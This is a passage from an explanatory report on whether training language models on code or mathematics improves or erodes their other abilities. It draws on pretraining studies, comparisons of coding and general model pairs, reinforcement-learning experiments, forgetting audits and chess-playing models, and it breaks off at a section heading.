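Neither study provides much evidence about commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger. VentureBeat reported that Cohere's researchers expected their results to hold in larger models because the pattern was similar at both sizes they tested. But in the comparisons they describe at 2.8 billion weights, every model had been trained on some code, so those comparisons don't show how training with code differs from training without it. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) warns that small experiments on data mixtures may not predict what happens in larger models.

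That paper compared mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code and found that the effects varied even between similar tests. MNLI and RTE both test whether one sentence follows from another, but in models with a billion weights, more code went with lower scores on MNLI (a correlation of −0.68) and slightly higher ones on RTE (+0.25). The authors suggest that RTE's simpler format may suit a model trained on code, but with only three levels of code, chance is also a good explanation.

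### Is it the code or the explanations around it?

The newest large experiment suggests that earlier researchers credited code with benefits that came from something else. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled 10 trillion tokens and separated "pure" code, stripped of comments, from material that mixes code with explanation, such as programming tutorials and question-and-answer pages. They then pretrained models with and without the pure code, keeping the mixed material in both versions.

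Pure code greatly improved programming. In a model with 5 billion weights, the average programming score was 35.4% with code and 23.1% without. But the models trained without it did better at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that code lowered mathematics scores by 14.4% in relative terms in their main comparison. They also trained four other models, which give a less dramatic picture:

| Model | All mathematics, with code / without | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
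|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 36.2 / 38.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 31.6 / 32.9 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| 5 billion weights | 45.1 / 46.6 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| 1 billion weights | 20.1 / 25.1 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

"Experts" are sub-networks within a model, which uses only a few of them for each token. Including code lowered overall scores by between 1 and 5 points. All four models did worse on MATH-500 with code, but all four did better on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard contest problems. In the main comparison, code had lowered the OlympiadBench score by 47%, so the claim that code does the most harm to the hardest mathematics looks doubtful.

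A simpler possible explanation for the mathematics losses is that the code did harm only by taking the place of mathematics data. When the researchers removed the code, they filled the gap with more of everything else, including mathematics. If a collection is 25% code and 10% mathematics, removing the code in this way raises the mathematics share to 13.3%, an increase of a third. Mathematics scores depend heavily on this data, since removing it from the 32-expert model cut the average from 36.2% to 17.7%.

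This would also reconcile the result with Cohere's, where the alternative to code was ordinary text. A model could easily learn more reasoning from code than from the average web page, but less mathematics than from a mathematics textbook.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to different definitions of code. Aryabumi and colleagues had counted web-page markup as code and also tried adding discussion threads and notebooks. Their own results fit this explanation. When they replaced 15% of the pure code in one model's training data with threads, notebooks and similar material, reasoning improved by 6.3% and coding fell by 9.4%. Explanations of code seem to have helped reasoning more than the code did. But carefully checked programming exercises improved both, so the quality of the code also matters.

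Zhao's team then tried to get the benefit without the code. They built a filter that recognises the indented structure of programs and used it to find mathematics texts laid out in the same way, with explicit steps and checks. Using more of these texts, without increasing the total amount of mathematics, raised the average mathematics score by 17.6% in relative terms and lowered coding scores by only about 1%. However, scores on GSM8K fell by 6.3%.

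In these experiments, the effects of code outside coding are mostly small and depend on what the code replaced. This gives little support to the idea that improving a model's coding automatically improves its reasoning. A developer that adds 10 points to a coding score by pretraining on more code could easily leave its model's other abilities almost unchanged.

### Comparing coding models with their general siblings

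Some companies release a general model and a coding version of it. Comparing the two is the nearest thing to a natural experiment with full-sized models, but the comparison is rough. Petty and colleagues point out that the coding version is usually the general model with extra training, using Code Llama and Llama 2 as an example. Any difference could therefore come from the amount of training as well as from the code.

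DeepSeek published an early pair in 2024. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, describe how they took a half-trained copy of the general model DeepSeek-V2, which had seen 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 6 trillion more. Of these, 60% were code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary language. They did the same with a smaller "Lite" version. These are some of the scores, after each model's later tuning:

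| Test | DeepSeek-V2 | Coder-V2 | V2-Lite | Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 53.4 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 30.8 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 86.7 | 82.3 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 79.7 | 83.9 | 48.1 | 61.2 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 61.4 | 60.0 | 42.8 | 28.7 |

The coding models recalled fewer facts and did better on BIG-Bench Hard, consistent with Cohere's experiments. The reasoning gain is hard to attribute to code, because the coding models had more training in total. The large one was trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, against 8.1 trillion for its counterpart, and the Lite one on 10.2 trillion, against 5.7 trillion. The Lite model gained more, as you would expect from its larger increase in training. Its 14-point loss on AGIEval is so out of line with the other results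 that a problem with the answer format may partly explain it.

The large model may recall fewer facts simply because it was trained on less general material. It was trained on about 6.0 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's general material (the original 4.2 trillion plus 30% of the later 6 trillion), while its sibling was trained on 8.1 trillion. Zhu and colleagues also blame a shortage of web data for the Lite model's weaker recall. But the Lite coding model was trained on slightly more general material than its sibling, 6.0 trillion tokens against 5.7 trillion, and still recalled fewer facts. This suggests that heavy training on code late in pretraining can make a model lose facts it would otherwise have kept, though the evidence is weak because the two models also had different fine-tuning.

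Comparing DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with DeepSeek-V2 shows little about how training for coding affects mathematics. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 75.7% on the MATH benchmark, close to GPT-4o at the time, but Zhu and colleagues don't list a score for DeepSeek-V2. The coding model also trained on a large new collection of mathematics pages, and its fine-tuning included more mathematics examples than coding ones, so any gain would come partly from that mathematics training.

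On tests of open-ended requests, the large coding model's score rose from 41.6 to 65.0 on Arena-Hard but fell from 38.9 to 36.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Technical questions may explain much of the Arena-Hard gain.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next

When Alibaba turned its general model Qwen3-Next into a coding agent, the model's mathematics scores rose sharply and its knowledge scores barely changed (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*). Both versions have 80 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The coding version was pretrained on trillions more tokens, including about 600 billion from whole software projects. The team then trained specialist copies for jobs such as web design and software repair, and taught a single model to imitate all of them.

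| Subject | Test | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | GPQA | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | SuperGPQA | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 82.9 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 69.6 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics | HMMT, February 2025 | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| Mathematics | HMMT, November 2025 | 68.1 | 75.6 |

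The first four changes are no larger than the normal variation between repeated runs. But steady scores on multiple-choice tests don't rule out a loss of factual knowledge. DeepSeek's large coding model gained a point on MMLU but lost 4 to 6 points on tests where it had to produce the fact itself. The Qwen Team reports no tests of that kind for this pair, and no writing tests.

The mathematics gains are too large and consistent to dismiss. The team attributes them to reasoning skills carried over from coding, which is plausible. During reinforcement learning on software repair, the model learned to increase the average number of steps it took from 50 to 130. Working for longer and checking the result would also help in a mathematics contest.

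Direct practice is an equally good explanation, because the extra training included material from mathematics websites. That material ran up to 30 September 2025, so it could have included questions and solutions from the first three contests in the table. The November contest came later, and the gain there was 7.5 points, compared with 13 to 16 on the two earlier 2025 contests. Leaked questions could explain that difference, but they are unlikely to explain the November gain. The gain on AIME 2024, which had been public longest, was smaller still at 6 points, although Qwen3-Next had less room to improve on it.

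Specialising in coding raised some coding scores and lowered others. With the new model, scores rose from 51.8% to 58.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 52.9% to 66.2% on a test of editing code in several languages. They fell from 89.0% to 86.6% on a test of short functions and from 66.6% to 63.6% on writing database queries. The team also found that a model trained on recordings from one harness gained much less when it worked in another.

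The team tried to protect the model's general ability. It kept most of the extra training material natural and used as little model-written practice material as it could, because it expected that too much would make the model over-specialised. The result may therefore be a best case. A model trained with less care could lose more general ability, and its launch announcement might not include the tests that would reveal the loss.

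### GPT-5.2's writing

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is the best-known case of a company admitting that a more technical model wrote badly. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found the model's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had limited bandwidth and had decided, for good reason, to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, adding that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

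Altman's explanation is that OpenAI's staff spent their time on coding and neglected the model's writing. Alternatively, the coding training itself may have damaged the model's prose, for instance by rewarding terse, technical answers. Suppose a model scores 70 on a writing test before its coding training. If it still scores 70 afterwards while a rival trained more on writing reaches 80, the cause is neglect. If it drops to 60, the coding training did damage. In both cases, a user who compares the finished model with the rival will find that the rival writes better.

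The difference between neglect and damage matters when judging a coding gain. A company can fix neglect by hiring more people or spending more on writing, without giving up any coding ability. If coding training damaged the model's writing, the company may have to accept a lower coding score or keep training the model on writing throughout the coding training. Petty's two settings separate similar causes in pretraining. One setting adds code while keeping the amount of text the same, so a loss there can't come from missing text.

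Altman is in a good position to know where OpenAI put its effort, but he offered no measurements. Neglect is also the more comfortable explanation for a company that sells one model for both coding and writing. Comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5 can't show whether that explanation is right, because they are different models, not the same model before and after coding training. GPT-4.5 may also be an unusually high standard, since OpenAI promoted it partly for its writing.

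An earlier release gives some support to Altman's view. In August 2025 Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* judged GPT-5 clearly better than previous OpenAI models at both coding and creative writing. That is one journalist's impression, but it suggests a company can improve both in the same release. Altman said even models built for coding should "write well, too", and that he hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

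A later version that both wrote and coded better would show that the two goals are compatible. It wouldn't show what went wrong with GPT-5.2's writing, because extra writing training could help whether coding training had made the writing worse or OpenAI had neglected it. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same writing test on copies of GPT-5.2 saved just before and just after its coding training.

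## What later training on code and mathematics does to other abilities

Several research groups have compared small open models before and after training on code or mathematics, though they mostly tested mathematics, science, puzzles and instruction following, not prose. In their experiments, training on either code or mathematics often improved the other, did little for factual knowledge, and sometimes made models worse at following instructions. Many of the largest drops in score occurred because the scoring program couldn't read the models' answers.

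### Coding practice for a small model

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,000 coding problems. They ran the experiment twice, once on the base model, which had only been pretrained, and once on Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The base model's score on HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, rose from 70.1% to 80.5%. The table shows the results on tests unrelated to coding.

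| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Tuned, before | Tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 50.8% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 10.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 17.9% | 13.9% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Zebra (logic grids) | 0.3% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 32.1% |

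The base model got worse on four of the five tests, while the tuned model improved on four. The AIME 2024 changes mean very little, because the test has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each and each model's score changed by only one question. The base model's drop on MATH-500 is about 1.8 standard errors by the formula used for GSM1k, so luck could explain that too.

Li and colleagues looked at the base model's answers and blamed their format. The coding problems had a rigid structure, and after training on them the model often formatted its answers to other questions in a way the scoring program couldn't read. Suppose the program looks for a number in a marked place at the end. A model that works out the correct answer, 42, but writes a Python function that returns it gets no credit.

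A model that fails in this way can still solve the problem. A clearer prompt or a more flexible scoring program can recover the answer, whereas a model that has forgotten how to solve the problem needs more training. Format failures are still a nuisance for customers whose software expects answers in a certain format. Li and colleagues don't count how many of the wrong answers were format failures, so we can't tell how much of the loss these failures explain.

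Another of their experiments shows how much prompt layout can change a score. They trained the tuned model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, then tested it on MATH-500 with different layouts. It scored 73.2% with the layout used in training and 1.8% with Alibaba's standard layout. The model's weights were the same both times, so the difference can't be due to a loss of mathematical ability between the tests.

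The base model's big gain on Zebra probably also came from learning how to present an answer. Coding practice raised its score to 31.2%, almost exactly what the tuned model scored without any coding practice. Training the base model on mathematics also raised its Zebra score, to about 20%. It could probably already solve some of these puzzles before this training.

The tuned model's results are therefore a better guide to how training on code affects reasoning, and they show little harm. The tuned model also lost less coding ability when trained on mathematics. Training on Countdown cut the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%, but the tuned model's fell only from 82.9% to 79.9%.

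### Which abilities improve together

Training on code seems to help mathematics more than knowledge of the world. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks. Models whose reinforcement learning covered only code gained an average of 9.5 points on coding and 15.4 on mathematics. Across all the models trained on code, mathematics or both, scores on questions about medicine, law, finance and facts in tables fell by 0.3 points.

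The averages for code-only training come from five models with very different results. Their changes in coding scores ranged from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 30.1, and both extremes came from the same project. The average 15-point gain in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how much any one model will gain.

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 knowledge questions. Training on mathematics improved coding more reliably than training on coding improved mathematics. Both kinds of training lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tasks. In the mathematics run, the gap between subjects the model had trained on and those it hadn't grew with more training, then levelled off.

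The copy trained on knowledge questions also got worse at them, so we can't conclude that code caused the knowledge losses. A model this small may get worse at such questions whatever it is trained on. Training on one subject also doesn't always lower scores on others. When Hu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, its average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

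Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model in one area improves its performance in others, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one of six areas at a time. Training in other areas often improved performance in mathematics, coding and science, but performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables improved mainly when the models trained on those same tasks.

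Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern with a 4-billion-weight model, although they didn't test code. These were its scores before and after each kind of practice:

| Practice | MATH-500 | Knights and Knaves | Mixed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% → 66% | 21% → 30% | 2% → 6% |
| Science | 42% → 63% | 22% → 26% | 2% → 4% |
| Knights and Knaves | 36% → 61% | 21% → 98% | 3% → 6% |
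| Mixed puzzles | 40% → 58% | 20% → 33% | 2% → 29% |

Training on puzzles about liars raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Both groups of researchers suspect that the models had seen so much mathematics in pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning could help them use it, but that the puzzles required skills they hadn't yet learned.

Again, the gains could instead come from learning to present answers properly. Yang and colleagues' model started at about 10% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test where guessing would score 25%. Mathematics practice raised its score to 19.6%, which they count as a benefit to science, although it is still worse than guessing. Cheng, Hao and colleagues took more care over this by training each model until its scores levelled off. They found much the same pattern in their 32-billion-weight model, which was better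 at following instructions from the start.

If mathematics scores rise after almost any kind of training, gains in both mathematics and coding are weak evidence that a newly released model has improved in general. A gain on an unfamiliar kind of logic puzzle would be better evidence, provided the developer hadn't trained the model on similar puzzles.

Making the model larger didn't remove the limits on transfer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on mathematics. Mathematics scores improved at every size, but coding and science scores barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic grid puzzles.

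### Imitating answers or practising on questions

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model, excluding any with a wrong final answer. The other learned by reinforcement learning, making its own attempts and receiving a reward for each right answer.

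Both copies got much better at mathematics. The average score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with imitation and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. But on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation or following instructions, imitation cut the average from 45.7% to 21.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%.

Part of the damage from imitation must be failure to answer in the required format. HaluEval asks whether an answer contains made-up information, and the model has to reply yes or no. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the imitating copy scored 2.3%, so it can hardly have been giving readable answers. Its fall from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval is more worrying, because that test measures the ability to follow instructions.

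Huan and colleagues sum up each model's results in a "transferability index":

index = 100 × (average relative change on other tests) / (average relative change in mathematics)

A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse elsewhere. On the tests that need little reasoning, the index was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for imitation. The sign is informative, but the size is misleading because the index uses relative changes. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the conversation test from 10.0% to 28.2%, which counts as a gain of 182%. It raised the IFEval score from 69.2% to 70.0%, a gain of 1%. The conversation test accounts for almost nine tenths of the combined gain on the four tests.

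The researchers also checked over 20 public models and found that those tuned by reinforcement learning usually had a higher index. They argue that this is because imitation disturbs a model's internal workings more, but the evidence is mixed. In mathematics, the imitating copy's internal activity shifted more than twice as far as the other copy's, but on the tests that need little reasoning the two shifts were almost equal, at 38.2 and 36.9. A difference that small can't easily explain why one copy lost half its score and the other improved.

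The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* gives a more specific explanation, attributing the better transfer to "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from its own answers. On this account, supervised training on a model's own answers can also transfer well, and poor transfer comes from copying another model's way of writing.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They also trained a copy of Qwen by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems. These are some of the Qwen results, in per cent:

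| Test | Before | Imitation, mathematics | RL, mathematics | RL, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 11.9 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 61.1 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| ToolUse (calling other programs) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
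| HaluEval (made-up information) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 30.6 |

Imitation produced by far the best AIME score and some of the worst results elsewhere. A company that wanted an impressive mathematics result for a launch would have good reason to choose imitation. Reinforcement learning did much less damage but still lowered scores for following instructions and calling other programs.

Adding coding problems to the training raised the AIME score by another 13 points. Both copies of the model were trained on mathematics, so this is some of the better evidence that training on code can help with mathematics. Repeating the training would show whether the gain is reliable.

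Imitation lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 tests outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning lowered its scores on ten of them, nine by less than 5 points. The solutions Gemma imitated came from a Qwen model, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues think Gemma's scores fell more because Qwen's way of solving problems differed more from Gemma's own.

The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning is seriously flawed because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step can move the weights, was 50 times higher for imitation. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from imitation and how much from larger steps.

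### How practice changes a model's choice of strategy

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why the same training can help with one task and ruin another. They divide answering a question into picking a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to pick strategies that earned rewards, including on other questions that resemble the training questions, whether or not those strategies work there.

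If training continues for long enough, the theory gives this formula for the chance that the model picks a strategy that works on a new question:

P(works, after training) = P₀(favoured and works) / P₀(favoured)

- P₀ is the probability before training.
- A strategy is "favoured" if it has the most support from the training questions, with similar questions counting for more.
- A strategy "works" if it can solve the new question.

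Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with algebra 50% of the time, by checking every case 30% of the time, and with a rough estimate 20% of the time. It is then trained on exam problems, with rewards for algebra and checking cases but not for rough estimates. After training, it no longer uses rough estimates. The other two strategies keep the same ratio as before, so it uses algebra 62.5% of the time and checks every case 37.5% of the time.

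| The question needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Checking every case | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| A rough estimate | 0.2 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 |

The model in this example has the same abilities as before. It can still estimate, but it never does, so it now fails every question that needs an estimate.

Under the same theory, imitation is riskier than reinforcement learning because it favours only the strategies that appear in the examples, rather than every strategy that works on the practice questions. If the worked examples on similar questions mostly use algebra, the use of case-checking also drops to zero, even though it would have earned just as many rewards.

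The theory also explains how a model's score can rise while the range of questions it can solve shrinks. Suppose nine out of ten questions need algebra, one needs an estimate, and the right strategy always produces the right answer. With one attempt per question, training raises the model's average score from 47% to 56%. If the model gets 16 attempts per question and needs only one success, the share of questions it solves falls from 99.7% to 90%.

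### Evidence for the strategy theory

The researchers looked for such a shift by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen, both before and after its mathematics practice. They used another language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three methods before the practice but the same one in all 16 answers afterward.

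About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy the untrained model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The clearest example of a lost strategy comes from the copy of Qwen trained on both mathematics and code. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between every pair in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Before training, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first, which makes the sum quick to compute. After training, it failed all 1,024 attempts because its programs were too slow, even though its overall score on the benchmark containing this problem had risen from 19.7% to 31.6%.

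Other evidence that training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is much weaker. On AIME 2024, training on mathematics roughly doubled Qwen's score for a single attempt, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. That is a difference of two questions, and before the training Qwen had solved one of them three times and the other only once.

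The theory makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the list of strategies is fixed, that training questions don't interfere with each other, and that training runs until nothing changes. Real training stops earlier, so an unfavoured strategy would become rare without disappearing. To predict a score from the choice of strategy, the theory also assumes that practice doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new question.

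The theory is also hard to use for forecasting, because nobody can list all of a large model's strategies and measure how closely each new question resembles the training questions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues use it mainly to interpret results they already have, and because it allows both gains and losses, it can fit most results.

Some of the reported failures don't look like a wrong choice of strategy. In one, Qwen had to call a program to look up five facts about axolotls. Before mathematics training, it made a single correct call. Afterwards, it made the same call, then simulated further conversation and repeated the call, so it got no credit. In another, the trained model accepted a false claim about which of two magazines came first. Its reply was in the right format, so the answer itself was wrong, but a single example doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

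### Counting forgotten answers

Average scores can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training, but 100 right answers have become wrong and 100 wrong ones have become right. The average hasn't changed, but a user who relied on one of the answers that used to be right now gets a wrong one.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted changes in models' answers, question by question, for almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. General models given further pretraining on code or mathematics showed low to moderate forgetting, with the mathematics models forgetting more. Larger models forgot slightly less. Base models trained to reason, through imitation or reinforcement learning, made large gains in mathematics and logic. They generally forgot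 little, but lost more in general knowledge and most on questions about culture.

Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the changes due to lucky guesses. In the example above, if each question has four options, about 67 of the original right answers were probably lucky. Under their formula, about 13 of these turn wrong after training. That looks too low, because a model that is still guessing will miss about 50 of the 67. Their figures may therefore overstate forgetting, which would make the low to moderate results more reassuring.

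Harmon and colleagues found that imitation and reinforcement learning caused similar amounts of forgetting, which seems to contradict Huan and colleagues. Differences between their tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and gave untuned models a few examples to teach them the format, so their audit mostly measured knowledge. Much of the damage Huan and colleagues found was to models' ability to follow instructions and give readable answers. Harmon and colleagues noticed this problem too. Without examples of the format, a coding model might answer a question about the US president and then continue with computer code.

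Damage to a model's behaviour can be easy to miss. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Thomson Reuters, tracked a wide range of behaviour in seven models with up to 80 billion weights. The researchers trained the models on legal and medical material, so their results bear on code only indirectly. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored slightly higher on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its results on tests in several languages fell by 16.4%.

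After imitating legal examples, Llama and Gemma models also gave answers that were more than a third shorter and had less formatting. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, but this shows that specialised training can change a model's style in ways that nobody intended and that a coding benchmark would not reveal.

### What limits the losses

Mixing subjects is the best-supported way to limit losses, provided the mixture includes the ability the developer wants to keep. Li and colleagues tried several mixtures on their base model. The table shows the model's average scores in each subject. The coding score in the last row is calculated from the published overall average.

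| Practice | Mathematics | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
| Mathematics | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2% | 75.1% | 25.3% |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1% | 74.9% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% |
| All three | 49.8% | 73.6% | 49.7% |

Combining mathematics with code cost almost nothing in either subject. But variety alone didn't protect the model. Practising mathematics and puzzles together cut its coding score by more than 22 points, and adding code to that mixture brought the score back. Puzzle scores were best when the model practised nothing else. (The runs with mathematics also allowed longer answers during training, so the mixture wasn't the only difference.)

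Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a model trained on all six of their areas generally matched or beat models trained on one. The mixture contained as many problems from each area as the specialists had practised on, so it was six times as large. Specialised training can still produce a higher score on a particular benchmark. Their general 32-billion-weight model scored 34.9% on AIME 2024, against 47.5% for a model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a focus on mathematics. But the general model did better on all three coding tests and on questions about tables.

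Training a model on subjects one after another is riskier than mixing them. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% in science after training on science, but 25.4%, about the level of guessing, after further training on mathematics. When it trained on mathematics first and science second, it scored 40.8% in science. With three subjects, the average score was 69.3% for the best order, 56.3% for the worst, and 71.9% when the subjects were mixed.

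The difficulty of the practice problems can also matter. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model mainly on the harder mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval than a model trained on the full range of difficulty. A developer preparing for a hard benchmark could easily make the same trade without noticing.

Adding general training material protects an ability less reliably than adding examples of that ability. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal examples with a broad set of ordinary instructions, they found no consistent benefit, as some abilities were preserved better and others worse.

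A lower learning rate should limit forgetting, because the weights move less at each step, but the experiments on code and mathematics provide little direct evidence for this. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation, but it also used a learning rate 50 times lower. Separating the two causes would require repeating the imitation run at several lower rates and checking how much of the mathematics gain remained.

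There is better evidence for using reinforcement learning instead of imitation, at least for preserving how a model behaves. Besides the experiments with Qwen and Gemma, Thede and colleagues compared imitation with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Under matched conditions, imitation lowered the models' results by an average of 12.7% and preference training by 2.7%. When they tried reinforcement learning on some of the medium-sized models, average forgetting was about as low as with preference training, though some of those models got worse at following instructions.

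Preference training complicates the on-policy explanation. Thede and colleagues trained models on ready-made pairs of answers rather than the models' own fresh attempts, yet the models forgot little. This kind of training discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, which may have protected them.

Other remedies mostly limit new learning as well as forgetting. A developer can average the weights of the old and new models (merging) or train only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Thede and colleagues found that both methods reduced forgetting only to the extent that they also reduced what the model had learned about law. Harmon and colleagues also found that merging didn't reliably help.

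### From small models to frontier models

None of these experiments used a frontier model. Most of the tests of coding practice used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, and the largest controlled test used a model with 32 billion. Frontier developers also mix many more subjects into training, train for far longer and check for damage along the way.

The format failures are the least likely to carry over to larger models. They were worst in base models, and a company that sells a chatbot or coding agent will make sure it can follow instructions. The finding that unpractised skills may not improve is more likely to carry over, since Tan and colleagues saw it in a model with 72 billion weights. But a frontier developer may leave very few common skills unpractised.

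It is unclear whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues found slightly less forgetting in larger models, Thede and colleagues found no consistent pattern, and Tan and colleagues found that larger models lost more on logic grids. Longer training could also worsen the losses, since the gap between practised and unpractised subjects grew with training in Hu and colleagues' small model.

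Qwen3-Coder-Next is the closest case to a frontier model. It kept its multiple-choice knowledge scores, but its developers published no writing tests. Experiments on small models show that narrow training can change how a model answers as well as what it knows. Coding training could therefore have harmed GPT-5.2's prose, but these experiments can't show whether it did or by how much.

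## What games show about general ability

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on coding practice with a frontier model, but they can test the finished model on something its developer probably didn't train it for. Games are convenient for this because a program can quickly set up new positions, the rules determine who won, and developers are unlikely to have trained their models on the more obscure games. In a full game, the opponent's replies also soon lead to positions that nobody has recorded, so memorised moves stop being useful.

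Testers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating, the scale chess players use, which works like the Arena's ratings. If player A is rated d points above player B, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 91%. Ratings can only be compared within the same group of players, so a model rated 1400 among other AI models isn't necessarily as good as a person rated 1400.

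### Training a model for one game

Developers can train a model to do well at a popular game, as they can for any other benchmark. *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master* (2025) describes ChessLLM, a language model trained further on a dataset of chess games with over 20 billion tokens. The model reached a rating of 1788 and won 61% of its games against the lowest skill level of Stockfish, a free chess program. These results show real chess ability, but they don't show how well the model would do at anything else.

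A system's chess rating may not measure the ability of its language model. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a model with 4 billion weights and a grandmaster-level rating of 2697. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains that Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network evaluates the position, and a small language model turns that evaluation into a move and an explanation. The network alone is rated 2987, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

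### The chess anomaly of 2023 and 2024

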